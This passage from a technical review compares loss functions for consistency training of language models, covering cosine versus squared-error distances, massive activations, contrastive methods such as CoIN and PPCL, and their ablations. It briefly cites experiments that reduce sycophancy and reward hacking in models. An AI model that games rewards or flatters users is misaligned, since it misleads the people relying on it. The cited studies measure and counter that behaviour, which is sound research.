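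Filtering the references is an obvious safeguard, and Irpan and colleagues had used it eight months earlier. They warned that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the model already behaved safely. People have to design this filter, and it checks for safety, not accuracy. They describe their method as enforcing consistency even on questions that the model gets wrong, so a wrong reference answer such as "Sydney" could pass the filter.

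Africa and Mani came close to testing a filter. For each prompt, the faulty model wrote several answers, a separate reward model picked the best, and the faulty model trained on it. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. This doesn't show that filtering fails, because the procedure kept the best answer to every prompt even if all the candidates were sycophantic, whereas a filter would discard such prompts. The reward model may also have favoured agreeable answers. The training used written answers, so it didn't test ACT with filtered references.

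Taking the reference from a model without the fault may work better. In a test on reward hacking, Africa and Mani replaced half of the faulty model's training answers with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the fault, and the reduction in reward hacking doubled. Answers from a 70-billion-parameter model without the fault shrank the reduction to about a tenth. For a hidden-state loss, an earlier version of the same model is the more natural source, because its vectors have the same size and largely the same meaning.

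Filtering removes every question that the model gets wrong on the reference phrasing, even if it gets another phrasing right. If correct answers are available, it is better to use the phrasing that produced the right answer as the reference for that question. If the model gets every phrasing wrong, no choice of reference can help, and the training loss needs a term for the correct answer, like the one Sadanandan and Behzadan added.

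## Squared error, cosine and other distances

An alignment loss measures the distance between the variant's hidden state and a target. ACT uses squared error and MLPCT uses cosine distance. One state can be further from the target than another under squared error but closer under cosine distance, and the gradients of the two losses can differ in size by a factor of thousands.

### Four formulas and their gradients

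Let $h$ be the variant's hidden state and $z$ the target, each with $d$ coordinates. The squared error between them is

$$
\|h-z\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(h_i-z_i)^2
$$

The gradient of squared error with respect to $h$ is $2(h-z)$, so each training step pulls $h$ straight toward the target $z$, in proportion to the gap. Squared error penalizes differences in both direction and length, but it gives large gaps a lot of influence, since one coordinate with a gap of 10 adds as much to the loss as 100 coordinates with a gap of 1.

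Many implementations divide the sum by $d$, which gives the mean squared error. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, this makes the loss 4,096 times smaller. As written, Irpan and colleagues' formula sums over coordinates and Africa and Mani's averages over them, yet both papers multiply the result by $10^{-4}$.

Smooth L1 limits the influence of large gaps. For a gap $e$ in one coordinate and a threshold $\beta$, often set to 1, it is

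$$
s(e)=\begin{cases}e^2/(2\beta) & \text{if } |e|<\beta\\ |e|-\beta/2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The gradient is $e/\beta$ below the threshold and 1 or −1 above it. A coordinate with a gap of 100 therefore has the same gradient magnitude as one with a gap of 2, if both gaps are above the threshold.

Cosine distance depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

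$$
1-\cos\theta=1-\frac{h\cdot z}{\|h\|\,\|z\|}
$$

With $\hat h$ and $\hat z$ as the same vectors scaled to length one, its gradient is

$$
\nabla_h(1-\cos\theta)=-\frac{1}{\|h\|}\big(\hat z-\cos\theta\,\hat h\big)
$$

The gradient of cosine distance with respect to $h$ is perpendicular to $h$, so a small gradient step changes the direction of $h$ but, to first order, not its length. The gradient has magnitude $\sin\theta/\|h\|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the vector it is compared with. It is smaller for longer states and shrinks to zero as the two vectors align. It is also zero when they point in opposite directions, where the distance is greatest.

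The subtracted term in this gradient doesn't prevent the kind of collapse that matters here, because all the states can still point in the same direction, which brings the loss to zero. Wang and colleagues, who derive the gradient for their loss on correct solutions, say the term prevents a trivial collapse to a single point. Cosine distance does prevent a model from lowering the loss by shrinking its states. If the target isn't frozen, shrinking every state to a tenth of its length cuts the squared error a hundredfold but leaves every angle unchanged.

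The last option is to scale both vectors to length one and then take the squared error. This turns out to be cosine distance again, multiplied by two:

$$
\|\hat h-\hat z\|^2=1+1-2\,\hat h\cdot\hat z=2(1-\cos\theta)
$$

Ignoring length makes some sense for a hidden state. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward block, and once more before computing the output probabilities. If two final hidden states point in the same direction, they give the same next-token probabilities regardless of their lengths. Length matters in the middle of the network, however, because each layer adds its update to the unscaled state, and the same update changes the direction of a short state more than that of a long one. Two states with the same direction but different lengths can therefore point in different directions after later layers.

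### An example with one large coordinate

Suppose a reference state of (100, 1, 0) has two variants. The first, (100, 0, 1), swaps the two small coordinates. The second, (90, 1, 0), only reduces the large coordinate by 10%.

| Distance from (100, 1, 0) | To (100, 0, 1) | To (90, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, summed | 2 | 100 |
| Smooth L1, summed, threshold 1 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Cosine distance | 0.0001 | 0.0000006 |
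| Squared error on unit-length vectors | 0.0002 | 0.0000012 |

Squared error puts the second variant 50 times further away than the first, but cosine distance puts the first about 160 times further away than the second.

If the large coordinate carries little information about the prompt and the small ones record which country it mentions, the first variant is the serious mismatch. Most of the squared error, however, comes from the second, harmless mismatch. Cosine distance ranks the two correctly, but the large coordinate makes all three vectors nearly parallel, so even the serious mismatch has a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Without that coordinate, the cosine distances would be 1 for the first variant and 0 for the second.

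The gradients differ even more than the distances. At (100, 0, 1), the gradient of the squared error has length 2.8, while the gradient of the cosine distance has length 0.00014, which is 20,000 times smaller. For two states of the same length $L$ at a small angle, this ratio is about $2L^2$. Switching distances without changing the loss weight can therefore greatly change the strength of the alignment term.

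Rescaling the coordinates removes the disagreement. If we divide the first coordinate of all three vectors by 100, the squared errors become 2 and 0.01, and the cosine distances become 0.5 and 0.0014. The first variant is now much further away by both measures.

### Large coordinates in real hidden states

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe "massive activations", exceptionally large values in a few coordinates, as pervasive in language models. They trace these values to one feed-forward block, which outputs them when a particular coordinate of its input exceeds a certain size. That input coordinate is always the same within a model but varies between models.

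Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, measured the size of each coordinate in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, averaged over all layers and over the tokens of 64 texts. The largest coordinate was between 32 and 83 times as large as the median one. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the largest averaged 4,448 and the median 54. These averages don't show whether the large values occur at ordinary tokens or only at a few special ones, which matters for a loss that compares only the end of the prompt.

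The same researchers show how much these coordinates can inflate cosine similarity. They compared the hidden states of Qwen3 4B with those of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same text, after mapping both to a common size. The average similarity was 0.88, and it fell to 0.29 when they excluded the largest 1% of coordinates. A high cosine similarity between two phrasings is therefore weak evidence that a model represents them alike, unless unrelated prompts score clearly lower.

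Sometimes a single token can hide all the differences between inputs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares words by averaging their hidden states. In causal models, nearly every pair of words, even random pairs, had a similarity of about 1.000 until the analysis left out the first position. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) helps explain this. Once a token in Qwen3 4B acquires a massive activation, its hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the input, so a cosine loss at that token has almost nothing to reduce.

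Leaving the large coordinates out of the loss made results worse when Yang and colleagues trained a small model to match a larger one's hidden states. Both models read the same text, so the experiment did not test reworded or wrapped pairs. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 11.3% to 5.6% when the hidden-state loss was the only loss. It fell from 54.8% to 42.0% when they matched only the last layer and also trained on the larger model's output probabilities.

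This doesn't prove that the large coordinates carry useful information. Leaving them out also strengthens the loss, since a drop in similarity from 0.88 to 0.29 raises the cosine distance from 0.12 to 0.71. In these experiments, a stronger hidden-state loss was harmful even with the large coordinates left in. Raising the weight of the last-layer loss a thousandfold reduced accuracy from 54.8% to 33.9%.

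A milder remedy is to standardise the hidden states before comparing them. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) subtracts a mean from each layer's values and divides the result by a standard deviation, both measured once before training. This stops layers with large values from dominating the loss. However, all the coordinates in a layer share the same mean and standard deviation, so a very large coordinate still dominates within that layer. Measuring both separately for each coordinate would fix this, much as dividing by 100 did in the example.

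### The distance ablation for MLPCT

Gautam and colleagues compared all four distances on wrapped pairs. They trained Gemma 3 4B with MLPCT for one pass over 4,000 sycophancy prompts, varying only the distance function used to compare feed-forward states. Before training, the model's biased reasoning rate was 0.532.

| Distance | BRR after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.070 | 87% |
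| Smooth L1 | 0.094 | 82% |
| Squared error | 0.164 | 69% |
| Squared error on normalised vectors | 0.358 | 33% |

The gap between cosine and smooth L1 could be noise. All the scores in these ablations are multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 questions. Sampling error would then be a little over 0.01 on each of the two scores, and each setting was trained only once. Squared error is far enough behind that its gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

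Squared error may have done worse for reasons unrelated to its shape, though. All the runs used the same learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, in a set-up whose default was cosine distance, whereas Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method they compared. Squared error also works well on the residual stream, where ACT used it and removed more bias than MLPCT did with cosine distance. Still, the better result for smooth L1 fits the idea that a few large gaps dominate the squared error, because smooth L1 differs from squared error mainly in limiting the influence of large gaps.

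### Why normalised squared error did so badly

The last row of the table is puzzling because normalised squared error is twice the cosine distance, yet it came last and cosine distance came first. Gautam and colleagues say that normalising destroys informative differences in magnitude between active and inactive features. But normalising divides every coordinate by the same number, so a feature that was 80 times as active as another remains so. It removes only the overall length, which cosine distance also discards.

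The length of the feed-forward state vectors should hardly matter in Gemma 3. The model rescales the output of each feed-forward block to a standard size before adding it to the residual stream, so doubling the state would leave the result essentially unchanged. A separate run with cosine distance and a setting called "normalize" switched on reached a BRR of 0.064, better by 0.006 than without the setting. If the setting scales the vectors to length one, it can't change the cosine, and the difference is noise.

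A likelier cause is the scale of the loss, although this is an inference, since the paper does not give its formula for normalised squared error. Standard functions for mean squared error average over coordinates, which would make the loss

$$
\frac{1}{d}\|\hat h-\hat z\|^2=\frac{2(1-\cos\theta)}{d}
$$

A feed-forward state in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 coordinates. If the squared error is averaged over these coordinates after the states are scaled to unit length, the loss and its gradient would be 5,120 times smaller than with cosine distance. At the same learning rate, this alone could have made training much slower, which would be consistent with the BRR falling only part of the way.

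Yang and colleagues compute squared error on unit-length vectors and divide it by the number of coordinates. For two models with the same architecture, this loss began about 1,800 times smaller than the loss on outputs, so they multiplied it by 1,000 to make the two comparable.

But a small loss can still train a model effectively. Adam-family optimisers divide each gradient by its recent size, so a constant factor cancels out when there is only one loss. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, training on a loss of this form alone, with no multiplier, raised a small model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 25% to 46% within ten steps. Scale can explain the MLPCT result only if something prevented this cancellation. For example, the gradients may have been so small that rounding, or the tiny constant Adam adds to its divisor, affected the updates.

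The code that Gautam and colleagues released should show how they computed the loss and set up the optimiser. One extra run would also test whether scale was the problem. Multiplying the averaged loss by 5,120 makes it exactly equal to cosine distance, so if scale was the problem, the BRR should be close to 0.070.

### Distances between attention patterns

An attention pattern is a probability distribution, so AttCT can use distances designed for probabilities. Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses over 5,000 training steps. Two used the squared error between attention weights, either for each head or averaged over heads. Two used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of them with an extra term for the added text. The other three were the squared distance between attention output vectors, a loss based on entropy, and a combination of Kullback–Leibler divergence on the weights and squared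 distance on hidden states.

The Jensen–Shannon losses fell most smoothly and stayed near 0.01. The loss for matching attention outputs was the least stable and grew exponentially in later layers. The squared-error losses were in the hundreds. The researchers chose Jensen–Shannon for its smooth, bounded curve, but they give no bias scores for the other candidates. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Jensen–Shannon reduces sycophancy the most, since a smooth curve doesn't guarantee a better-behaved model. It is also unclear which model they used, because they name Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, but describe the loss as flat across "all 32 layers", the number in Llama 3.1 8B.

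The difference in scale is not very informative about the distances themselves. The squared distance between two probability distributions can never exceed 2, and neither can an average of such distances, so values in the hundreds must come from summing over many heads and positions or from a multiplier.

Jensen–Shannon divergence has a mathematical advantage over Kullback–Leibler divergence because it stays finite for wrapped pairs. The wrapped prompt gives some attention to added text that the plain prompt doesn't contain, so the plain prompt's pattern has zero weight there. This makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the wrapped pattern to the plain one infinite. Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each pattern with the average of the two, which is above zero wherever either pattern is. It never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

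Jensen–Shannon divergence also keeps a useful gradient when little attention is left on the added text. If a head's attention pattern differs from the plain one only in giving a small share $\alpha$ to that text, the divergence is about $0.35\,\alpha$, while the squared error is at most $2\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=0.01$, the slope with respect to $\alpha$ is about 0.35 for Jensen–Shannon and at most 0.04 for squared error. Squared error therefore does little to reduce small shares, even though many of them across heads and layers could still add up to a changed answer.

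### A comparison from diffusion language models

Peng, Fox and colleagues also found an advantage for cosine distance over squared error in *Don't Retrain—Align* (May 2026). They converted Qwen3 models, which write from left to right, into diffusion language models, which start with blanks and can fill them in any order. During training, the new model receives a text with some tokens blanked out, while a frozen copy of the original model receives the complete text. An alignment loss at every layer pulls the new model's hidden states toward the original's. The two inputs differ only in the blanked tokens, so they are not paraphrases.

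On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model aligned with cosine distance solved 18% of the problems on a single attempt and 31% within ten. The model aligned with mean squared error solved 12% and 25%. A model trained without any alignment solved 24.9% within ten attempts, so squared error appears to have added almost nothing on that measure. Peng and colleagues suggest that the useful signal is in the direction of the hidden states. Their lengths vary between layers, between tokens and during training, and can dominate a squared error.

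This is plausible, but the comparison favours cosine. Only the distance changed, so both versions used a loss weight of 10, which the researchers had chosen because it worked best with cosine. With cosine, halving that weight reduced the single-attempt score from 18% to 9.9%, and doubling it reduced the score to 11.3%. Both are below the 12% for squared error, which the researchers tested only at a weight of 10. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a six-point gap in the ten-attempt score is about ten problems, and the paper reports no error bars. A fairer test would tune the weight separately for each distance, and it would need reworded pairs to measure paraphrase invariance.

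## Contrastive losses, which also push different prompts apart

Squared error and cosine distance only pull hidden states together. If training brings the two Australia prompts closer together but also brings "What is the capital of Austria?" closer to both, neither loss penalizes the second change. A contrastive loss does, because it compares each prompt with its paraphrase, called the positive, and with prompts that mean something else, called negatives. The loss falls when the positive is closer to the prompt than the negatives are.

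### The formula and an example

Let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden state and its paraphrase's, and $s_j^-$ its similarity to negative $j$. The usual contrastive loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_j e^{(s_j^- - s^+)/\tau}\Big)
$$

The similarities in the fraction act as scores for the options in a multiple-choice question, where the paraphrase is the right answer. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences between the similarities affect the loss.

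Suppose the question about Australia's capital has a similarity of 0.95 to the command that rewords it, 0.80 to the Austria question and 0.70 to a question about Australia's largest city. At a temperature of 0.05, the two negatives contribute $e^{-3}\approx0.050$ and $e^{-5}\approx0.007$, so the loss is $\log(1+0.050+0.007)\approx0.055$. At a temperature of 0.5, they contribute 0.741 and 0.607, and the loss is about 0.85.

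The loss pulls on the paraphrase about equally at both temperatures. Its derivative with respect to $s^+$ has magnitude 1.07 at temperature 0.05 and 1.15 at 0.5. But the temperature changes how the loss divides its push among the negatives. The Austria question gets 88% of the push at 0.05 and 55% at 0.5.

If we add a request for a pancake recipe, with a similarity of 0.10, it contributes $e^{-17}$, or about 0.00000004, at a temperature of 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, it would raise the loss by about 0.07. With a low temperature, the model therefore learns almost only from hard negatives, which are examples that lie close to the prompt but mean something different.

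Negatives make collapse expensive. If every prompt had the same hidden state, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss would be $\log(1+K)$ for $K$ negatives, or 1.10 for two. A loss that only matches pairs would be zero. (A fully collapsed model would get no gradient from the contrastive loss either, because the gradient of cosine similarity vanishes for parallel vectors. But to get there from a working model, training would have to raise the loss.)

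The contrastive loss is also easier to satisfy because the paraphrase only has to be closer than the negatives. If the paraphrase has a similarity of only 0.5 and the negatives have 0.1 and 0, the loss at a temperature of 0.05 is 0.0004, although the cosine distance to the paraphrase is still 0.5. Relative closeness is enough for a search engine, which ranks documents, but two hidden states that far apart can easily lead to different answers.

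### CoIN

Several later methods build on CoIN, the contrastive method that Yan and colleagues published in 2024. Yan and colleagues used 25 datasets with fixed answers from the FLAN collection, which has ten hand-written instruction templates per dataset. For a grammar task, an original example might combine the instruction "Is this sentence grammatical?" with a correct sentence and the answer "yes". The positive example has a different instruction, such as "Does this sentence follow the rules of English?", with the same sentence and answer. The negative example keeps the original instruction but has a faulty sentence and the answer "no". Because only the negative has the same instruction as the original, a model that groups examples by the wording of their instructions gets a high loss.

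Yan and colleagues first tried using prompts from other tasks as negatives. The loss fell quickly but robustness barely improved, as the pancake example would suggest, since models already represent different tasks differently.

The similarities come from the hidden state of the last token, after the answer, at a temperature of 0.05. A cross-entropy term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$, trains the model to give the correct answer. The paper prints the combined loss as

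$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoIN}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}+\max\!\Big(\lambda,\ \mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}}\Big)\Big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}
$$

with $\lambda=1000$. The text calls $\lambda$ an upper bound on the weight, but a maximum makes it a lower bound. The difference is large. If the cross-entropy is 0.5 and the contrastive loss 0.055, an upper bound gives a weight of about 9, which makes the two terms equal. The printed formula gives a weight of 1000 and makes the contrastive term 110 times larger than the cross-entropy.

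The paper's own results suggest that the contrastive term's weight has an upper bound. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy was about the same as without the contrastive term, although under the printed formula that term would have been at least as large as the cross-entropy. With $\lambda=10^8$, accuracy on instructions with typing errors, replaced words or random characters at the end was still between 64% and 68%, compared with 45% to 50% before training, so the model was evidently still learning the tasks from the cross-entropy term. Sadrieh also describes the weight as capped. Anyone reusing the formula should check it against the code that Yan and colleagues released.

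They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA, and tested it on ten datasets with instructions it hadn't seen, which they altered using methods from the PromptBench benchmark. The baseline was Alpaca trained with cross-entropy alone on the same data, including the reworded instructions.

| Test instructions | Cross-entropy only | CoIN | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
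| Typing errors | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 |
| Words replaced with similar ones | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 |
| Random characters at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Reworded | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, slightly less than the 2.9-point average of these rows. The gain was smallest on reworded instructions, even though every positive example in training was a rewording.

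Much of the improvement also comes from one dataset, MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy on MRPC with typing errors rose from 52.1% to 72.4%, which contributes 2.0 of the 3.8 points in the second row. A contrastive loss may help with a task about equivalent meanings for reasons that have little to do with how the instruction is worded.

### The comparison with plain training on several phrasings

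Sadrieh and Štefánik tested whether CoIN and PPCL, which penalises differences in output probabilities, add anything to ordinary training on several phrasings. They trained base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on up to 10,240 examples from each of 48 datasets. The 11 test datasets cover logical inference, word senses, pronoun reference and common sense, none of which appear among the training tasks. The phrasings come from human-written templates, which reword the instruction and often change the layout.

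Ordinary training can arrange the templates in several ways. The researchers compared four:

- Single: one template per dataset, as in standard instruction tuning.
- All shuffled: every template, mixed at random.
- All in one batch: every phrasing of an example goes into the same batch.
- One at a time: each batch uses a single template.

The table gives the average Rouge-L score across templates, with the score on the worst template in brackets.

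| Method | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.514 (0.308) | 0.634 (0.416) | 0.479 (0.210) | 0.639 (0.519) |
| All shuffled | 0.554 (0.406) | 0.668 (0.485) | 0.531 (0.310) | 0.642 (0.458) |
| All in one batch | 0.556 (0.452) | 0.655 (0.467) | 0.524 (0.379) | 0.648 (0.464) |
| One at a time | 0.563 (0.449) | 0.653 (0.462) | 0.534 (0.363) | 0.645 (0.493) |
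| PPCL | 0.521 (0.368) | 0.659 (0.480) | 0.531 (0.316) | 0.649 (0.470) |
| CoIN | 0.529 (0.392) | 0.673 (0.480) | 0.511 (0.302) | 0.643 (0.530) |

On the two small models, training with one template per batch beat both CoIN and PPCL on the average and on the worst template. The extra training steps from using more templates don't explain the gains over a single template. After five passes on a single template instead of one pass, the small models averaged only 0.519 and 0.494.

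CoIN did better on the larger models. It had the highest average on Qwen3 8B, which Sadrieh and Štefánik name as the one exception to their conclusion. It also had the best worst-template score on Llama 3.1 8B, where every other method that used several templates did worse than the single template. PPCL had the highest average on Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.001. Its lead was clearer when the researchers scored the models by which of the listed answers they ranked first. Neither method was reliably better across models.

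All the methods left a large gap between the best and worst templates, which Sadrieh and Štefánik put at 40–57% of the average score. The top of that range comes from single-template training. Averaging their raw scores over the four models gives gaps of 42% for one template at a time, 43% for CoIN and 47% for PPCL.

In Sadrieh's thesis, too, some plain schedule usually does as well as CoIN and PPCL, but the best schedule is different. Shuffling all the templates gave the best accuracy of the plain schedules on three of the four models, and one template at a time was best only on Llama 3.2 1B. It's unclear from the two studies which plain schedule to use.

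The contrast with the original CoIN result is harder to explain. Both studies compared CoIN with training on several phrasings, so a weak baseline isn't the reason. Yan and colleagues tested on tasks the model had seen in training. Sadrieh and Štefánik used new tasks, but they also tested on new examples from the training tasks, and even there CoIN failed to beat the plain schedules on most models.

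Poor tuning is another possible reason. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate separately for each model and loss, but they tuned PPCL's weight only on the two small models and took CoIN's temperature and weight unchanged from Yan and colleagues. They acknowledge that a full search might narrow the gaps, but doubt that poor tuning explains them entirely, because each loss strongly changed the quantity it penalises, at least on some of the data. This evidence is weaker for CoIN, since a loss can also change its target too much and do harm elsewhere.

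### CoIN separated the answers more than the prompts

To find out why the methods gained so little, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured what each loss had changed. For CoIN, they computed separation, which is the average similarity between hidden states of the same example in different templates minus the average similarity between those of different examples. High separation means that the states reflect content more than wording. They measured it at the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins to answer.

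| Model | Answer: CoIN | Answer: best other method | Prompt: CoIN | Prompt: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.779 | 0.016 | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.757 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.736 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.022 |

At the answer, CoIN did far better than every other method. At the end of the prompt, it led by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and some plain schedules did better on the Llama models.

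The design of the training examples may explain this, since a positive always has the same answer as the original and a negative always has a different one. A hidden state that recorded only the answer the model has just read, such as "yes" or "no", would fully satisfy the loss.

The position also makes the loss easy to satisfy without affecting anything useful. In the last layer, the hidden state at the final answer token is used only to predict what follows the answer, usually the end of the text, so the model can rearrange these states freely and still produce the same answers. The loss can improve how the model processes the prompt only indirectly, through weights used at both positions.

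The consistency that PPCL learned did not carry over to new tasks. On new examples from the training tasks, it gave the Llama models the most similar output probabilities across templates. For Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence between templates was 0.024, compared with 0.109 after single-template training. But the plain schedules with several templates had already reduced it to between 0.026 and 0.033, so PPCL had little left to improve. On the unfamiliar test tasks, its divergence was 0.088, the highest of any method, compared with 0.070 for a single template.

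### Moving the contrastive loss to the prompt

One remedy for CoIN is to apply the loss at the last prompt token, before the model has seen the answer. Sadrieh tried this on the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. The separation at that token rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3, but the separation at the answer fell to almost zero.

The average Rouge-L score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 points on Qwen. Sadrieh also measured how much the score on a single example varied between templates, excluding examples that the model got wrong in every template. This variation stayed the same or grew slightly. Both models did worse than they did with shuffled templates and no contrastive loss.

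This is the most direct evidence that better-organised hidden states are not enough to make a model robust. Across training methods, greater separation at the last prompt token tended to accompany higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38 on the test tasks, but deliberately increasing the separation didn't improve accuracy. The separation may be a by-product of whatever makes a model better at the task.

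The choice of layer may also explain the result, in which case the approach could still work. In the last layer, the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the first word of the answer. Two prompts with different answers can need the same first word, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Austria is Vienna". The contrastive loss pushes their states apart even though the next-word probabilities should be almost identical. Negatives at an earlier layer would conflict less with the model's predictions. Sadrieh's experiment changed only the position, so it doesn't rule out that a different layer, temperature or weight would have worked.

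### Conflicts between templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between the plain schedules to conflicts between phrasings' gradients. The gradients of at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 64% of the trainable weights in Llama 3.1 8B and 57% in Llama 3.2 1B. The average cosine similarity between two phrasings' gradients was about 0.54 on both models. When all the phrasings share a batch, the opposing parts of their gradients cancel, which can't happen within a single step when each batch uses only one template.

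The five gradients agree substantially, since at least two of them differ in sign on only 57–64% of the weights, compared with about 94% by chance for five unrelated gradients. Different examples in the same template also give different gradients, and without a figure for those it isn't clear how much of the conflict comes from the wording. Using one template per batch doesn't remove the conflict, because the opposing updates still occur in successive steps.

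The scores only partly support Sadrieh and Štefánik's explanation that putting all phrasings in one batch narrows the gap mainly by lowering the best scores. On both small models, this schedule also had the highest worst-template score of any method (0.452 and 0.379).

An experiment in Sadrieh's thesis provides better support by acting on the conflict directly. The method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest entries of each phrasing's gradient, picks the dominant sign for each weight and averages only the entries with that sign. This roughly halved the variation between templates within an example on the two small models. The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Some of the added consistency also came from models giving the same wrong answer to every phrasing.

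Contrastive and matching losses both need two phrasings of the same example in one step, or at least stored hidden states for one of them. This seems to conflict with training on one phrasing at a time. If the cross-entropy term also trains on both phrasings, the step combines gradients that the one-at-a-time schedule applies in separate steps.

### A contrastive loss in reinforcement learning

The most favourable results for a contrastive loss come from agents that act in text-based worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained models to choose actions based on a written description of a goal, a scene and the possible moves. The two environments were TWC, which consists of household tasks such as putting objects where they belong, and BabyAI-Text, which requires moving around a grid.

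The researchers presented the same information in four formats. Two differed only in the order of the parts, a third put tags around each part, and the fourth paraphrased the information in running prose. Pairs of prompts in different formats are closer to reworded pairs than to wrapped ones, but much of the text, such as the description of the room, is the same in every format.

Their loss uses squared distance and a fixed margin in place of a temperature. With $z$ for the hidden state of a situation in one format, $z^+$ for the same situation in another format and $z^-$ for a different situation in the first format, it has the form

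$$
\mathcal{L}=\max\big(\|z-z^+\|^2-\|z-z^-\|^2+1,\;0\big)
$$

The loss is zero when the negative's squared distance is at least 1 greater than the positive's. As in CoIN, the negative has the same surface form as the original.

Aissi and colleagues compared two ways of using the four formats. One model learned to act in all of them through reinforcement learning. The other learned to act only in the first format, while the contrastive loss aligned its hidden states across all four. They then tested both on a fifth format that neither had seen, using household tasks:

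| Model | Success, trained in all formats | Success, one format plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

The grid environment gave weaker results. Averaged over the four training formats, success for the 78-million-parameter model was 52% with the contrastive loss and 49% without it, with wide variation between runs. For the 780-million-parameter model it was 82% with the loss and 85% without it.

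Before training, the smallest model's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 for different situations in the same format, and 0.38 for the same situation in different formats. The contrastive loss changed these to 0.91 and 0.81. Format therefore still mattered more than content, although the loss is meant to produce the reverse. Reinforcement learning in all four formats left the similarity across formats at 0.37, yet average success on the household tasks was 88%, compared with 80% after training in a single format. A model can evidently become more robust without its hidden states becoming more similar across formats.

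These results are also hard to transfer to current chat models. Flan-T5 uses two-way attention on its prompt, so the first token can represent the whole text, and Aissi and colleagues applied the loss to that token. GPT-Neo has causal attention, so they had to add a special token at the start and let it attend to everything after it. This gives every later token access to a summary of the full prompt, which may help even without the loss.

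### Pulling together against pushing apart

These experiments don't show what the negatives contribute, because Yan and colleagues, Sadrieh and Štefánik, and Aissi and colleagues did not train versions of their models that only pulled the positives together.

In the closest test, Wang and colleagues aligned different solutions to the same mathematics problem. They compared five losses on Qwen3 4B, applying each at the token just before the final answer and with the same weight. They also combined three of them with the loss that pulls correct attempts together. The scores are averages over four competition benchmarks.

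| Loss added to reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.74 |
| Pull correct attempts together | 49.68 |
| Push correct attempts away from incorrect ones | 41.19 |
| Push incorrect attempts apart | 44.42 |
| Push all attempts apart | 45.25 |
| Pull all attempts together | 42.61 |
| Pull correct together, push correct from incorrect | 42.30 |
| Pull correct together, push incorrect apart | 47.02 |
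| Pull correct together, push all apart | 39.92 |

The combination most like a contrastive loss pulls correct attempts together and pushes them away from incorrect ones. It scored 42.30, so adding the push removed nearly all of the eight-point gain from pulling alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the push is redundant with reinforcement learning, which already favours correct attempts over incorrect ones. That would explain why pushing alone brings no gain, but not why it cancels the gain from pulling.

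Pushing all attempts apart scored 3.5 points above the baseline, although Wang and colleagues expected it to work against the natural tendency of correct solutions to converge. Some of the differences in score are probably noise, as in their comparison of token positions.

The test also differs from paraphrase training in what it pushes apart. Its incorrect attempts answer the same problem as the correct ones and may share most of their reasoning, whereas a negative in CoIN has a different input that calls for a different answer. The table's results are a reason to test pulling alone before adding negatives, but no one appears to have directly compared pulling with and without negatives on reworded prompts, with everything else held constant.

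### What negatives cost and what they protect

The usual argument for negatives is that they prevent collapse. A frozen target also rules out complete collapse without negatives, as does a cross-entropy term on correct answers that differ between prompts. CoIN already includes a cross-entropy term of this kind.

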